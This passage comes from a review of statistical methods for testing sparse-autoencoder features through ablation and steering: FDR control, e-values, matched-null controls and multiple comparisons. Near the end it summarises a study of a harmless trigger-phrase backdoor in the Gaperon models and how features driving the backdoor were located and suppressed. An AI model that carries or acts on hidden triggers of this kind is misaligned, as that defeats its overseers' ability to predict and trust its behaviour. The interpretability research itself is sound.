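At a target of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features, with a threshold of 0.158. The rule caps 1 plus the number of features with W at or below −0.158 at 12.9 (10% of 129), so at most 11 features had a W that low. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule selects either no features or at least ten at a 10% target.

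The paper concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because a feature with a weak signal may miss the threshold. The paper's results suggest that some did. W was positive for 332 features, so at most 180 were negative. If useless features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, no more than about 180 of the positive ones are useless, which leaves at least 150 with some signal. Even if all 129 selected features carry some signal, more than 20 others should too.

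Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If an SAE has split "positive review" across two features that always fire together, neither adds anything to the other, so the method may select neither, even though both track sentiment well. Strong correlations also reduce power in another way, because a knockoff copy that preserves them ends up very similar to its original.

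The 512 features are the most active of 32,768, or 1.6% of the dictionary, so the 25% can't be extended to the rest. The guarantee itself is also shakier than the paper suggests. Its list of contributions says that the method makes no assumption of normality, but the copies come from a normal distribution fitted to the features. The feature with the third-highest W fires on only 5% of the sentences, while a normal copy of it is practically never exactly zero, so the two aren't interchangeable. And the claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" treats an average over many repetitions as a limit on a single list. (The copies are random, and the study drew them once.)

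Enkhbayar acknowledges that a feature associated with the label may not have a causal role. Guo and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in general, no amount of associational data can determine what an edit would do. Two models could give the same output for every activation that ordinary text produces, and so have identical association scores, yet react differently when an edit pushes the activation in a direction that ordinary text never takes. Enkhbayar's 129 features are therefore candidates for a screen with edits, and their FDR doesn't apply to that screen's results.

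### When more data make the list longer

Dependence between features causes another problem that error rates don't measure. If one concept leaks into hundreds of features, all of them really are associated with the outcome, and corrections for multiple tests aren't designed to remove real associations. Cadei, Otchere and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *From Tokens to Policy*, where they looked for SAE features of satellite images that explain why anti-poverty cash grants help some people more than others. They never edited the image model, but the statistical problem is the same.

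To test their method, they used photographs of faces, an SAE with 9,216 features, and a simulated treatment whose effect depended on whether the person wore a hat or glasses. One feature matched hats best and another matched glasses best, so the correct result was those two features. As a baseline, they tested every feature separately with a Bonferroni correction at 5%. The correction limited false positives as intended: when the treatment effect was the same for everyone, the baseline selected a feature in at most 1.5% of the simulations at any sample size.

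When the effect did depend on hats and glasses, the baseline selected more features as the sample grew. It selected the most, about 600 on average, from the dense features, which are the SAE's values before the step that sets all but the largest 20 to zero. Few of the 600 are false positives in the usual sense. Each dense feature is a weighted sum of the entries in the same image vector, so nearly all of them vary at least slightly with hats or glasses, and a larger sample makes smaller differences significant.

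NEXIS, an alternative from Cadei and colleagues, tests each feature given the features already on its list. It adds the one with the smallest p-value if it passes a Bonferroni limit, then tests the rest again. When no feature passes, NEXIS retests each listed feature given every combination of the others and drops any that fail a test. With 2,000 simulated people and a strong effect, it returned exactly the two right features in all 50 simulations. When Cadei and colleagues randomly split the hat feature into two halves, NEXIS needed 3,500 people instead of 750 to do about equally well.

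By default, NEXIS also rejects any feature whose signal, in standard errors, is less than half that of the weakest feature already selected. This improves precision by removing features that carry leftover signal from a concept already on the list, but it also removes real effects that are much weaker than the others, however large the sample. A similar rule in the example screen would reject most of the 300 weak features once the strong ones had been selected.

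A feature screen could do the same by keeping the selected features ablated while testing the rest, but each feature added to the list would then require another pass through the dictionary.

### Stopping early with e-values

Suppose a team checks every feature after 100, 200, 300 and 400 runs per arm and calls it effective as soon as its p-value is 0.05 or less. Each check on its own would pass 5% of null features, but 12.6% pass at least one of the four. In the example screen, that is about 1,220 false positives instead of 484. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the team chose the number of runs without looking at the results.

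E-values avoid this restriction. An e-value is a number, zero or positive, whose average is at most 1 for a null feature. Large values are evidence against the null, because a null feature's e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. An e-process is an e-value that researchers update after every run and that remains valid whenever they stop.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains e-processes as the wealth of someone who bets against the null. For an ablation, the bettor could start with 1 unit and run each prompt with and without the feature. If the behaviour disappears with the ablation, the wealth grows by half. If the behaviour appears, the wealth shrinks by half, and if nothing changes, it stays the same. For a null feature, a change in either direction is equally likely, so the wealth stays the same on average. As in any fair game, no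 rule for when to quit can make the average gain positive. If ablation suppresses the behaviour, the wealth tends to grow. After 15 changes in the expected direction and none in the other, it is 438.

The e-BH procedure turns these values into a list. With m features and a target of q, sort the e-values from largest to smallest and find the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ m/(kq)

The procedure then calls the first k features effective. This is the same as running BH on the inverses of the e-values, but the proof is shorter and doesn't need independence. As with BH, a null feature on a list of length k contributes 1/k to the false share. To be on that list, its e-value E must be at least m/(kq), so 1/k is at most qE/m. Since E averages at most 1, the feature's average contribution is at most q/m. Adding up the m₀ null features gives an FDR of at most m₀q/m, which is the bound in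 *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025). The proof doesn't depend on how the features are related, so it allows shared prompts, split concepts and a shared baseline, as long as each e-value is valid on its own.

Suppose we bet on a 15-point increase for each feature in the example screen with 400 runs per arm. Each e-value is then the probability of the data under that increase divided by their probability under no effect. At a 10% target, e-BH finds about 10 features, nearly all strong, while BH finds 17. With a shared baseline that is 5 points too low, e-BH returns about 25 features, fewer than one of them null on average, whereas BH returned 109, 43 of them null. E-BH lets in fewer nulls here because it is stricter than it needs to be in an ordinary screen.

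These bets work better when the size of the strong effects is known, but a real team would have to guess it, and bad bets can require much more data. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, used related methods to check causal claims about circuits in GPT-2 Small. Bets that adapted to the variance of the data certified claims with 10 to 30 times fewer samples than a cruder bound.

Stopping at any time also requires each e-process to stay fair to someone who knows the results of all the others, because a team looks at all the features when deciding whether to end a screen. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give an example where this fails. One sequence of coin tosses reveals the next toss of another, and a bettor who quits just before each loss ends up with an average of 1.25 instead of 1. Something similar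 could happen in a feature screen that shares prompts and seeds but runs some features ahead of others. If one feature has finished 200 prompts and its near-duplicate only 100, the results of the first predict those of the second.

Running every feature on a prompt before moving to the next prompt avoids this problem, provided that new outcomes don't depend on earlier ones once the prompt is known. Otherwise the team can discount each feature's evidence, for example by taking the square root of its highest wealth so far and subtracting 1. This discount is valid for runs in any order, but a feature's wealth would have to peak at about 89,000 to count as 297.

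### Six features out of 89

Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applied e-BH to 89 candidate features of GPT-2 Small, using the same sentence-completion task with Mary and John as Elimadi. Khera ran the model with and without each feature and built an e-process for each feature from these pairs of runs. At a 5% target, e-BH selected six features, five of which already had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with normally distributed copies selected none on the same data.

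With six features on the list, each needs an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. A feature alone on the list would need 1,780. With the bets described above, reaching 297 takes 15 changed prompts in the expected direction and none in the other. A one-sided sign test at BH's limit for the sixth feature would need only nine, but the team would have to fix the number of prompts in advance. Screening many more features requires relatively few extra changes, because wealth grows exponentially. If the six features had come from 10,000 candidates, each would have needed an e-value of about 33,300, which takes 26 changes instead of 15.

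On a synthetic task with known answers, Khera found no false positives in any of ten repetitions. The target allowed an average of 5% of the findings to be false, so this also suggests that the method is conservative. The method found features with large effects more often than those with small ones.

The two methods test different hypotheses, so the result of six against none is not a comparison of their power. Khera's null hypothesis is that ablating the feature doesn't affect the model's performance on the task. The knockoff null is that the feature's activity adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Guo and colleagues give a toy case in which the two approaches give different results. Two features always have the same activity, but the model's output depends only on the second. A simple correlation would select both, and knockoffs can't favour either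 one because each makes the other redundant. Editing them one at a time shows that only the second matters.

Such cases also occur outside toy models. Guo and colleagues studied features that an association test had selected in GPT-2 and two Gemma models. They compared two predictions of the effect of ablating each feature, one based on the model's gradient and the other on the feature's association with the output. For about a third of the features, the gradient predicted an effect but the association predicted practically none. Almost none of these features ever fire on the last token, the only place where the association was measured.

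The knockoff+ rule may also have contributed to the empty list. At a 5% target, the rule selects either no features or at least 20, so if Khera used that rule and target, the list could not have had six features.

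## What should a feature's effect be compared with?

Every test so far has compared a feature's effect with zero. But an edit also pushes the activations away from the values the model normally produces, which can damage the output regardless of what the edit removes. A feature can therefore have a real and repeatable effect on a behaviour even if it is unrelated to that behaviour.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested a family of image-recognition models. They ablated one block (a processing unit inside the network) at a time by replacing its output with its average, and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. Block L2B4 seemed to matter most. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, with a McNemar p-value below 10⁻³⁸. They then added a disturbance at the same place, exactly as large as the one ablation had caused, but with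 its numbers shuffled so that it no longer matched anything the block had computed. Over ten shuffles, accuracy fell by an average of 1.29 points. The network is fragile at L2B4's position, so the ablation result is not evidence that the block computes anything important.

### Two null hypotheses

The **zero-effect null** is that the edit doesn't change the behaviour. The **matched null** is that the edit changes the behaviour no more than other edits of the same size in the same place. The results for L2B4 rule out the zero-effect null and fit the matched null well.

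The right null hypothesis depends on the claim. A team that only wants to lower the rate of some behaviour can test the feature's effect against zero, since a lower rate is useful even if a random direction would have produced it too. To claim that a feature represents deception, or that the model uses it to deceive, the team has to reject the matched null hypothesis that the feature's effect is no larger than that of a matched random direction.

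The two nulls can also rank features differently. Of the 12 blocks that Kousar and Zia tested in their smallest model, only L3B3 did significantly more damage than its shuffled version after a Holm correction. Ablating it did 0.23 points of damage, compared with 0.04 for the shuffled version. A cutoff of 0.5 points would have kept L2B4 and dropped L3B3.

Kousar and Zia also ran their test on two image models built only from attention layers, to check that it could detect a difference. In these models, the real and shuffled damage differed significantly in seven of 12 layers and eight of 12 blocks.

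### More runs and stricter corrections

With enough runs, almost any edit to an active feature will differ from zero. Suppose each of the 9,680 null features in the example screen has a small side effect on the behaviour, positive for some and negative for others, with a standard deviation of 1 point. None of them has any special connection to the behaviour. A Bonferroni correction at 5% then lets through:

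| Runs per arm | Standard error | Features with only a side effect that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.5 points | 0.1 |
| 3,200 | 1.25 points | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 points | about 3,090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 points | about 7,240 |

The correction is working properly, because these features do change the behaviour. It limits false claims that an effect differs from zero, and at a million runs most such claims are true. At 400 runs the noise is so large that the side effects hardly matter, so a team may not notice the problem until it does an experiment with many more runs.

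With 100,000 runs per arm, BH at 10% returns about 7,000 features when each is compared with zero. If the team instead compares each feature with a large pool of controls that have the same side effects, BH returns about 354: all 20 strong features, all 300 weak ones and about 34 others. A test against a minimum effect, such as TREAT, would also exclude the side effects if the minimum were large enough, but the team would still need controls to find out how large side effects usually are.

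### Building a matched control

A matched control should have a similar mean activity and a direction of similar length, because an ablation removes, at each token, a vector whose length is the feature's activity times the length of its direction. The control should also fire about as often, because ablating a feature that fires on few prompts can change few outcomes. It should be in the same layer, because some parts of a model are much more fragile than others. When Kousar and Zia disturbed two blocks by about the same amount relative to the surrounding activations, accuracy fell by 0.58 points at one and 0.08 points at the other.

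A feature's effect can be compared with the effects of other features in the same dictionary. Because these controls are real features, editing them resembles editing the tested feature even in ways that nobody thought to match. However, some of them may also affect the behaviour. If a team screens a whole dictionary and draws its controls from it at random, both groups contain about the same share of effective features, so any cutoff passes about the same share of each group and the comparison shows no difference. Dictionary controls work better when the team tests a short list of candidates that it chose by some other method.

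The pool of random circuits used for comparison can affect whether a circuit passes a test. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared published circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size. One test was whether removing the published circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random ones. To pass a binomial test at the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. All four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed when the random circuits came only from parts of the model outside the published circuit. But a circuit for completing Python documentation failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and could include parts of the published one.

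The other source is the edit itself. For an SAE feature, a team can shuffle the entries of its direction d and subtract f times the shuffled copy. This control acts at the same tokens and with the same strength as the real ablation. It suits a screen of a whole dictionary because a shuffled direction is unlikely to match anything the model uses for the behaviour.

Shuffled controls can disrupt a model too much, however, because shuffling may move large values into dimensions where the model normally has small ones. In the first layer of one comparison model, Kousar and Zia found that the shuffled control lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. So they ran a second control that keeps each number in place and flips its sign at random. This control is weaker because about half the numbers are unchanged, but in MambaVision both controls led to the same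 conclusions.

A control based on a single shuffle can also be misleading. For one block of another model, the real ablation looked 1.65 points worse than its control with one shuffle, but 0.32 points worse with ten.

A fair control for a patch is another patch of the same size. Replacing an activation with one from a random other input changes it more than ablating it to the average does, because two random activations differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as one differs from the average. Such a patch should therefore do more damage.

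### How many controls are enough

Gao and Zhao (2023), in *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics*, turn controls into p-values by ranking:

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of controls)

Their example has 740 proteins under test and 2,067 control proteins, which the treatment shouldn't affect. The experiment used one mouse per condition, so there were no repeat measurements from which to calculate a standard error for each protein, but the ranks can be calculated without one.

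This is the permutation formula with controls in place of shuffles, so the number of controls limits how small a p-value can get. With three controls, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Reaching the Bonferroni limit for 10,000 features would take 199,999 controls. The BH limit for the 17th feature on a list is looser and takes about 5,900. At 800 runs each, those 5,900 controls would add 4.7 million runs to the eight million in the example screen.

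One pool of controls can serve many features if those features resemble the controls in layer, size and firing rate, but extreme percentiles are hard to estimate precisely. Among 1,000 controls, about ten will lie above the true 99th percentile, give or take three. Only one is expected above the 99.9th, and seeing none or three would not be surprising. A team with few controls can fit a normal curve to them and use it to estimate the tail, but the p-values then depend on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

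The ranking method is valid if null features and controls are interchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other wouldn't change the joint distribution of the results. They don't have to be independent. Gao and Zhao prove that BH still controls the FDR when a single chance error shifts every result by the same amount, as an error in a shared baseline does. If the baseline is 5 points too low, every effect, including those of the controls, comes out 5 points too high, so the order of the signed effects stays the same.

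If some of the controls affect the behaviour, the p-values are too large and the screen loses power. If the controls have weaker side effects than the null features, the p-values are too small and the screen produces more false positives. Features that barely fire make bad controls because their side effects are too weak.

### The empirical null

A large screen can sometimes provide its own reference without any extra runs. Efron (2007), in *Size, power and false discovery rates*, expresses each result in standard errors, as a z-value. In theory, the z-values of null cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron replaces this with an empirical null, a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are estimated from the central peak of the screen's own results. This assumes that the peak consists mainly of null cases. Because the logarithm of a normal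 curve is a parabola, one way to estimate the two values is to fit a parabola to the logarithm of the z-value histogram near zero. The parabola's position and curvature then give the mean and standard deviation.

The choice of null distribution can matter a great deal. Efron's example compares 7,680 genes between four people with HIV and four without. The central peak of the z-values had a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.75, noticeably narrower than the theoretical value of 1. With the empirical null, 151 genes had an estimated probability below 20% of being null, but only 20 of those remained with the theoretical null.

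In a feature screen, side effects would widen the peak instead. In the example screen with 100,000 runs per arm and side effects of about 1 point, the z-values of the features without a special effect have a standard deviation of 4.6. An empirical null accounts for this spread and cuts the BH list from about 7,000 features to about 350, as the controls did.

It also corrects for a bad baseline. With 400 runs per arm and a shared baseline that was 5 points too low, BH returned 109 features, 43 of them null. The peak of the z-values was centred on 1.4 and had a standard deviation of 0.7. Correcting for both the centre and the standard deviation reduced the list to about 29 features, three of them null.

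The method depends on most features being null. Efron reports that the fitted mean and standard deviation are nearly unbiased when more than 90% of cases are null. A whole dictionary probably meets this condition for a narrow behaviour, but a list already filtered for relevance may not. If most features on the list have a small but specific effect, those effects form the peak, and the fit counts them as background. Separating widespread small contributions from side effects requires a control known to be unrelated to the behaviour.

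The shape of the peak can also cause problems. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) points out that Efron's method assumes a normal distribution, and that the paper's own alternative still assumes a symmetric one. Side effects on a model's performance are unlikely to be symmetric, because random disturbances usually make a model worse. All 12 single-block ablations in Kousar and Zia's smallest model lowered accuracy.

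Fitting a single null distribution to features of different kinds can also produce false positives. Suppose half of the null features rarely fire and have z-values with a standard deviation of 1, while the other half fire often, have larger side effects and have a standard deviation of 3. Most z-values near zero come from the first half, so a normal curve fitted to the centre has a standard deviation of about 1.1. About 630 of the 9,680 null features then lie more than four fitted standard deviations from zero, where a normal curve would put fewer than one. Fitting a separate null for each range of firing rates would avoid most of these false positives.

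Finally, *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* emphasises that the results are sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the fitted standard deviation is 10% too small, eight times as many null features pass the Bonferroni limit for 10,000 tests.

### Enriched features against matched controls

Researchers often name a feature after the text that activates it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how often ablating the feature supports that name. The study trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and used separate text for training the SAEs, choosing features and ablating them. Because features were chosen and tested on different text, a feature that looked good by luck when it was chosen had no advantage from that luck in the test.

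For each feature, the study found the next token that was most enriched where the feature fired, compared with that token's overall frequency. It took the 150 most enriched features from each of the four layers. It then ablated each one and measured how much the model's prediction error rose just before the associated token and how much it rose elsewhere. The score is

S = (rise before the token − rise elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

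Subtracting the rise in error elsewhere already removes damage that an edit does to all predictions equally. A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the error before its token rose.

Each feature also had three controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and mean activity but a different associated token. The study scored these controls on the tested feature's token. Of the 600 features, 191 had tokens that were too rare in the last part of the text, and four had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405 features and 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points.

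A limit of 1.96 standard errors is the usual one for a single test, and it doesn't correct for testing 405 features. If no feature had a specific effect, about 10 of the 405 (2.5%) would still pass in this direction by chance, but 183 passed. Even if 10 of those are false, they make up only about 6%, so the result doesn't depend on the missing correction. The same limit would be far too loose for searching all 6,144 features of one of the smaller dictionaries, where about 150 would pass by chance.

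The controls' rate of 0.5% is lower than the 2.5% expected by chance because they were judged by majority rule. Each feature was tested once, but its control counted as supported only if at least two of three controls passed. If each control passes independently with probability 2.5%, that happens 0.2% of the time. When only the first control for each feature is counted, 2% pass, which is about what noise would produce. Comparing the features' 45% with this 2% is fairer than comparing it with 0.5%, and just as convincing.

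In an earlier run of the study, 46% of the features and 7% of the controls passed. That run used a single control per feature, matched only on firing rate. The study lists seven later changes, all made after the first result was known. Besides the three controls, the extra matching on mean activity and the separate text, the main ones were:

- The associated token became the token after the one where the feature fires. Before, it was the token at that position.
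- The ablation now subtracts only the feature's own contribution, where it had erased everything along the feature's direction.
- The standard error now treats each text sequence as one independent unit, where it had treated each token as one.
- Features with too few occurrences of their token no longer count as failures. If they did, the 45% would be 31%.

Tokens in the same passage are not independent, so the old standard error was probably too small, which would push more controls over the limit. But the changes were made at the same time, so no one can tell how much each contributed. The majority rule explains only the last drop, from 2% to 0.5%.

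The 55% of features that the ablation test didn't support may still have an effect. To measure the test's power, the study also ablated positive controls, which are directions that should affect the associated token because they follow the gradient of the model's score for it. The test detected 90% of these controls in the two Pythia-160M layers. In the two Pythia-410M layers, ablating the controls often harmed other predictions more than the intended one, so they couldn't show whether the test works there. A second test, which activated features where they are normally inactive, supported 65% of the 405 features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, so the 65% is harder to interpret.

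### When a whole layer passes

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word or its variants. They ablated each feature and measured the change in the model's logit for that word, which is the word's score before conversion to a probability. As controls, they used other features from the same sparse autoencoder whose mean activity was within a factor of two of the ablated feature's.

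Cho and colleagues compared the two groups in each layer with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the effects and checks whether one group tends to rank lower than the other. They ran it on 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE and applied BH at 5% to the 208 p-values. In 178 layers, ablating single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating controls.

This count is about layers, and a layer can pass even if most of its features have no more effect than controls. Suppose a layer has 100 single-word features and 500 controls. If 25 of the 100 have a large effect and the other 75 behave exactly like controls, the expected p-value is about 0.00004. The correction for 208 tests applies to claims about layers, so it doesn't help a reader identify the 25 features.

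A layer's statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the effects in it. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, all 26 layers were significant, but the median change in the logit was −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the word by about 0.2%. With SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 of 32 layers were significant, and the median change was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%.

Cho and colleagues matched their control features on activity but not on firing rate. Ablating these controls had almost no effect on the chosen word, so comparing a feature's effect with theirs is not very different from comparing it with zero. The word's rank among the model's predictions stayed within twice its earlier value in at least 99.96% of cases.

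They therefore tried a stricter match. They had selected the single-word features for pointing towards the model's internal vector for the word, and any feature that points that way might affect the word. So they looked for controls whose directions were equally close to that vector, but found hardly any. In Gemma-2-2B, a typical feature had between zero and two suitable controls in a dictionary of 16,000, and in the four Llama layers they examined, a typical feature had none. They could pool 315 close matches across five Gemma layers and compare them with 590 single-word features. The single-word features still had larger effects in four of the five layers. The fifth had only 11 matched controls, too few to draw a conclusion.

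Each single-word feature had five controls in the main experiment, so ranking it against its own controls can't give a p-value below 0.17. A separate check on the Llama SAEs gives some evidence on single features. Of 2,872 single-word features, 88% lowered the logit for their word when ablated, and 70% changed it by more than 0.1. Finding how many of those changes exceed the effect of a matched edit would require testing each feature against a much larger pool of controls.

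## Which other choices add comparisons or change the result?

The example screen tests each feature once. A real steering screen might try four strengths, both add and subtract the feature's direction, and repeat each test on three sets of prompts. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 tests per feature, or 240,000 for 10,000 features. A second metric would double the number of tests, and so would a second layer, because each layer has its own dictionary.

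Suppose the team keeps a cutoff of 10 points and calls a feature effective if it passes any of its 24 tests. If the tests are independent, the expected number of null features called effective rises from 45 to about 1,030. Correcting for the extra tests does much less harm than ignoring them, since it raises Bonferroni's cutoff only from 16.1 points for 10,000 tests to 18.4 for 240,000.

If the team runs BH on all 240,000 p-values, its 10% target applies to combinations of a feature and a setting, not to features. Suppose ten strong features pass all 24 of their tests, giving 240 true positives. The target then allows about 27 false positives. If each of those comes from a different null feature, 27 of the 37 listed features are null. To avoid this, the team should first combine each feature's 24 results into one p-value and then run BH on the 10,000 p-values.

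### Another try or another question

Some extra tests are further attempts to support the same claim, while others address a new question. The difference depends on what the team would have written if a different option had worked. For example, a team might test the effect of pushing a feature at several strengths. If it would have announced "this feature controls refusal" after a success at any strength, it has made several attempts at one claim and has to correct for all of them. It is asking two questions if it planned to report the effects of both a weak and a strong push regardless of the results.

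| Choice | Several tries at one claim | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "Steering this feature works", at whichever strength did best | What does a small push do, and what does a large one do? |
| Layer | "The model has a feature for this", from whichever layer had one | Which layers allow control of the behaviour? |
| Metric | "The feature matters", by whichever measure passed | Does the edit shift the model's preference, and does it change the answer? |
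| Prompts | "The feature matters", on whichever set showed it | Does the effect extend to other wording? |
| Dictionary | "An SAE finds a feature for this", from whichever training run did | Do separately trained SAEs agree? |

A claim that the effect appears under every option needs no correction for the number of options, because a feature with no effect would have to pass all the tests instead of any one of them. This requirement reduces power: a feature with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

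### The best of several strengths

If a null feature passes one test with probability p, and the tests at k strengths are independent, it passes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the usual limit of p = 0.05, four strengths raise this from 5% to 18.5%.

Tests at different strengths are rarely independent, however. If a team compares all of a feature's strengths with the same 400 unedited runs, the estimates for a null feature have a correlation of 0.5. Sharing prompts and seeds can push it higher, since neighbouring strengths tend to change many of the same answers. At a cutoff of 10 points, the example screen would let through this many of its 9,680 null features:

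| Correlation between strengths | One strength | Best of four | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 180 | 356 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 163 | 295 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 100 | 137 |

Trying four strengths more than doubles the number of false positives, even when the estimates at those strengths have a correlation of 0.9. Reporting the highest estimate also overstates the effect. For a feature with no effect, the highest of four independent estimates averages +3.6 points, although each estimate averages zero.

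### Fixing the strength, testing the curve, correcting the maximum

The simplest remedy is to choose one steering strength beforehand. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) took 16 features of Llama-3.1 8B from an earlier study and kept their published steering coefficients, which range from 0.342 to 1.120. But one strength may not suit every feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) searched for each feature's smallest effective strength on a grid that ran up to 20. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features in one layer needed more than 20, compared with 46% in a later layer.

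A team also has to decide what "the same strength" means. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* compared two versions of a patch, built from the same features but with feature activity calculated differently. The first version made Llama-3.1-8B switch between "is" and "are" on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers scaled the second version to the same total length as the first, 11 of the 175 switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When they scaled it to change the model's output probabilities by the same overall amount, the two versions gave the same outcome on all 304 inputs. Matching the change in probabilities requires the model's outputs on the inputs being tested, so this method is better for diagnosing a disagreement than for setting a strength in advance.

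A second remedy is to test the whole dose-response curve, which is the rate of the behaviour at each strength. The team fits a line through the rates and tests its slope, so each feature has one p-value based on all the runs. Suppose a feature raises the rate by 3.75 percentage points per unit of strength, and the team does 400 runs at each of the strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features, the slope test detects this feature 57% of the time. Testing the four nonzero strengths separately, taking the best result and correcting for 40,000 tests detects it about 30% of the time.

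A straight line is a poor fit when a feature's effect changes in kind as the steering strength changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that is most active where the model disclaims being a person. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of +500 it often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and at +1000 the disclaimers were gone. Negative steering also reduced them, so the disclaimer rate rises and then falls as strength goes from negative to positive, and a line fitted to it could be nearly flat.

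A second feature had a curve of the same shape, but in that case the text had broken down. The usual checks for degenerate text, which look for loops and odd lengths, did not flag some settings where word variety had dropped to a third of normal. A curve of the behaviour's rate therefore needs a curve of text quality next to it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 top-ranked features under a preregistered plan and found no further coherent switch of this kind.

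The third remedy is to keep the maximum but compare it with the maxima from a permutation test, which records the largest effect at any strength each time a feature's runs are shuffled. This automatically accounts for the correlation between strengths, as long as the shuffles keep runs of the same prompt together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the same idea across features when ranking features by activity. They regrouped their text samples at random 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference over the whole dictionary.

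### A sweep that reports its best results

A backdoor is a hidden rule that switches a model to some chosen behaviour when a rare trigger phrase appears. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in the Gaperon models, which continue an English text in French or German when it ends with a particular three-word phrase. They trained SAEs at several places in the models and looked for features that cause the switch.

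For each SAE, they steered up to ten candidate features at four strengths on 100 English prompts without the trigger, and kept the highest rate of French or German. In their main tables, they then took the maximum over SAEs that differ in location, dictionary size and sparsity. The central comparison covers 12 SAEs, so its best result for French, 89%, is the highest of up to 480 rates. The confidence interval of 81 to 94% is the ordinary one for 89 successes in 100. They note in an appendix that the intervals don't correct for selecting the highest rate.

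Picking the highest of many rates hardly affects the 89% result. If every steered model had a 1% chance of writing French, the highest of 480 independent rates would typically be about 5%. The true background was probably below 1%, because the highest rate from the eight SAEs on attention and MLP outputs (the two kinds of component within a layer) was 2%. Selection matters more when the highest rate is small. In another part of the sweep, the highest French rate was 5%, with an interval of 2 to 11%. That interval doesn't account for picking the highest of many rates, so it isn't clear evidence of a rate above the background.

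A maximum is also a poor guide to the typical case. The other four SAEs in the comparison take the residual stream as input, the running total that each layer adds to. One produced the 89%, and the other three reached 4%, 1% and 1%, so a team that trained a new SAE on the same layer shouldn't expect 89%. Antoun and colleagues wanted to know whether a location ever allows control, and they gave every location the same search, so a maximum suits their question.

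Different maxima in the same row can come from different SAEs, which could make a location look better than any single SAE there. The appendix lists every run of the central sweep, so readers can check for this. Ablating the candidate features of the SAE with the 89% also suppressed French well, cutting its rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. The study counts any negative drop as zero, so ablating features that have no effect will show a small positive drop on average, even before anyone picks a maximum. The study's intervals, however, use the signed difference.

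### Margins and answers

The choice of metric affects the noise as well as the number of tests. When a model chooses between two answers, a yes-or-no measure records only which one it chose, while the margin (the difference between the two answers' logits) also records how far apart they were.

Suppose a model's margins on 400 prompts spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3 logits. An edit raises them by 0.1 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. The standard error of the average change is 0.025, so the effect is 4 standard errors from zero. Under greedy decoding, about 13 prompts gain the behaviour and 8 lose it. This net change of just over one percentage point is not statistically significant under McNemar's test.

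An edit can move the margin from 5 logits to 4 on every prompt without changing a single answer. Measuring the margin can therefore detect a real effect that would be missed by checking only the answers. Whether that effect matters depends on the claim being made.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, measured both on multiple-choice questions. They selected 55 features associated with wrong answers or uncertainty from SAEs for two small Gemma 3 models, after filtering out those that mainly tracked the prompt's format. They then edited each feature in five ways on questions not used for selection: setting it to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They compared the results with those of the same edits to randomly chosen active features.

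Whether selected features appear to have more or less effect than random ones can depend on which token positions are edited. Edits on the tokens of the question or the answer options moved the margin by an average of 0.187 for selected features and 0.146 for random ones (95% interval for the difference, 0.014 to 0.067). After adjustment for the size and context of the edits, the combined difference shrank to 0.021, with an interval that includes zero, though the difference remained for the answer options alone. At the last token of the prompt, selected features had less effect than random ones, 0.154 against 0.237.

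Answers rarely changed. In 41,280 edits on questions and options, the selected features turned a wrong answer into a right one 35 times and a right answer into a wrong one 36 times. They still corrected a larger share of initially wrong cases than random features did (0.189% against 0.058%), and the interval for this difference excludes zero.

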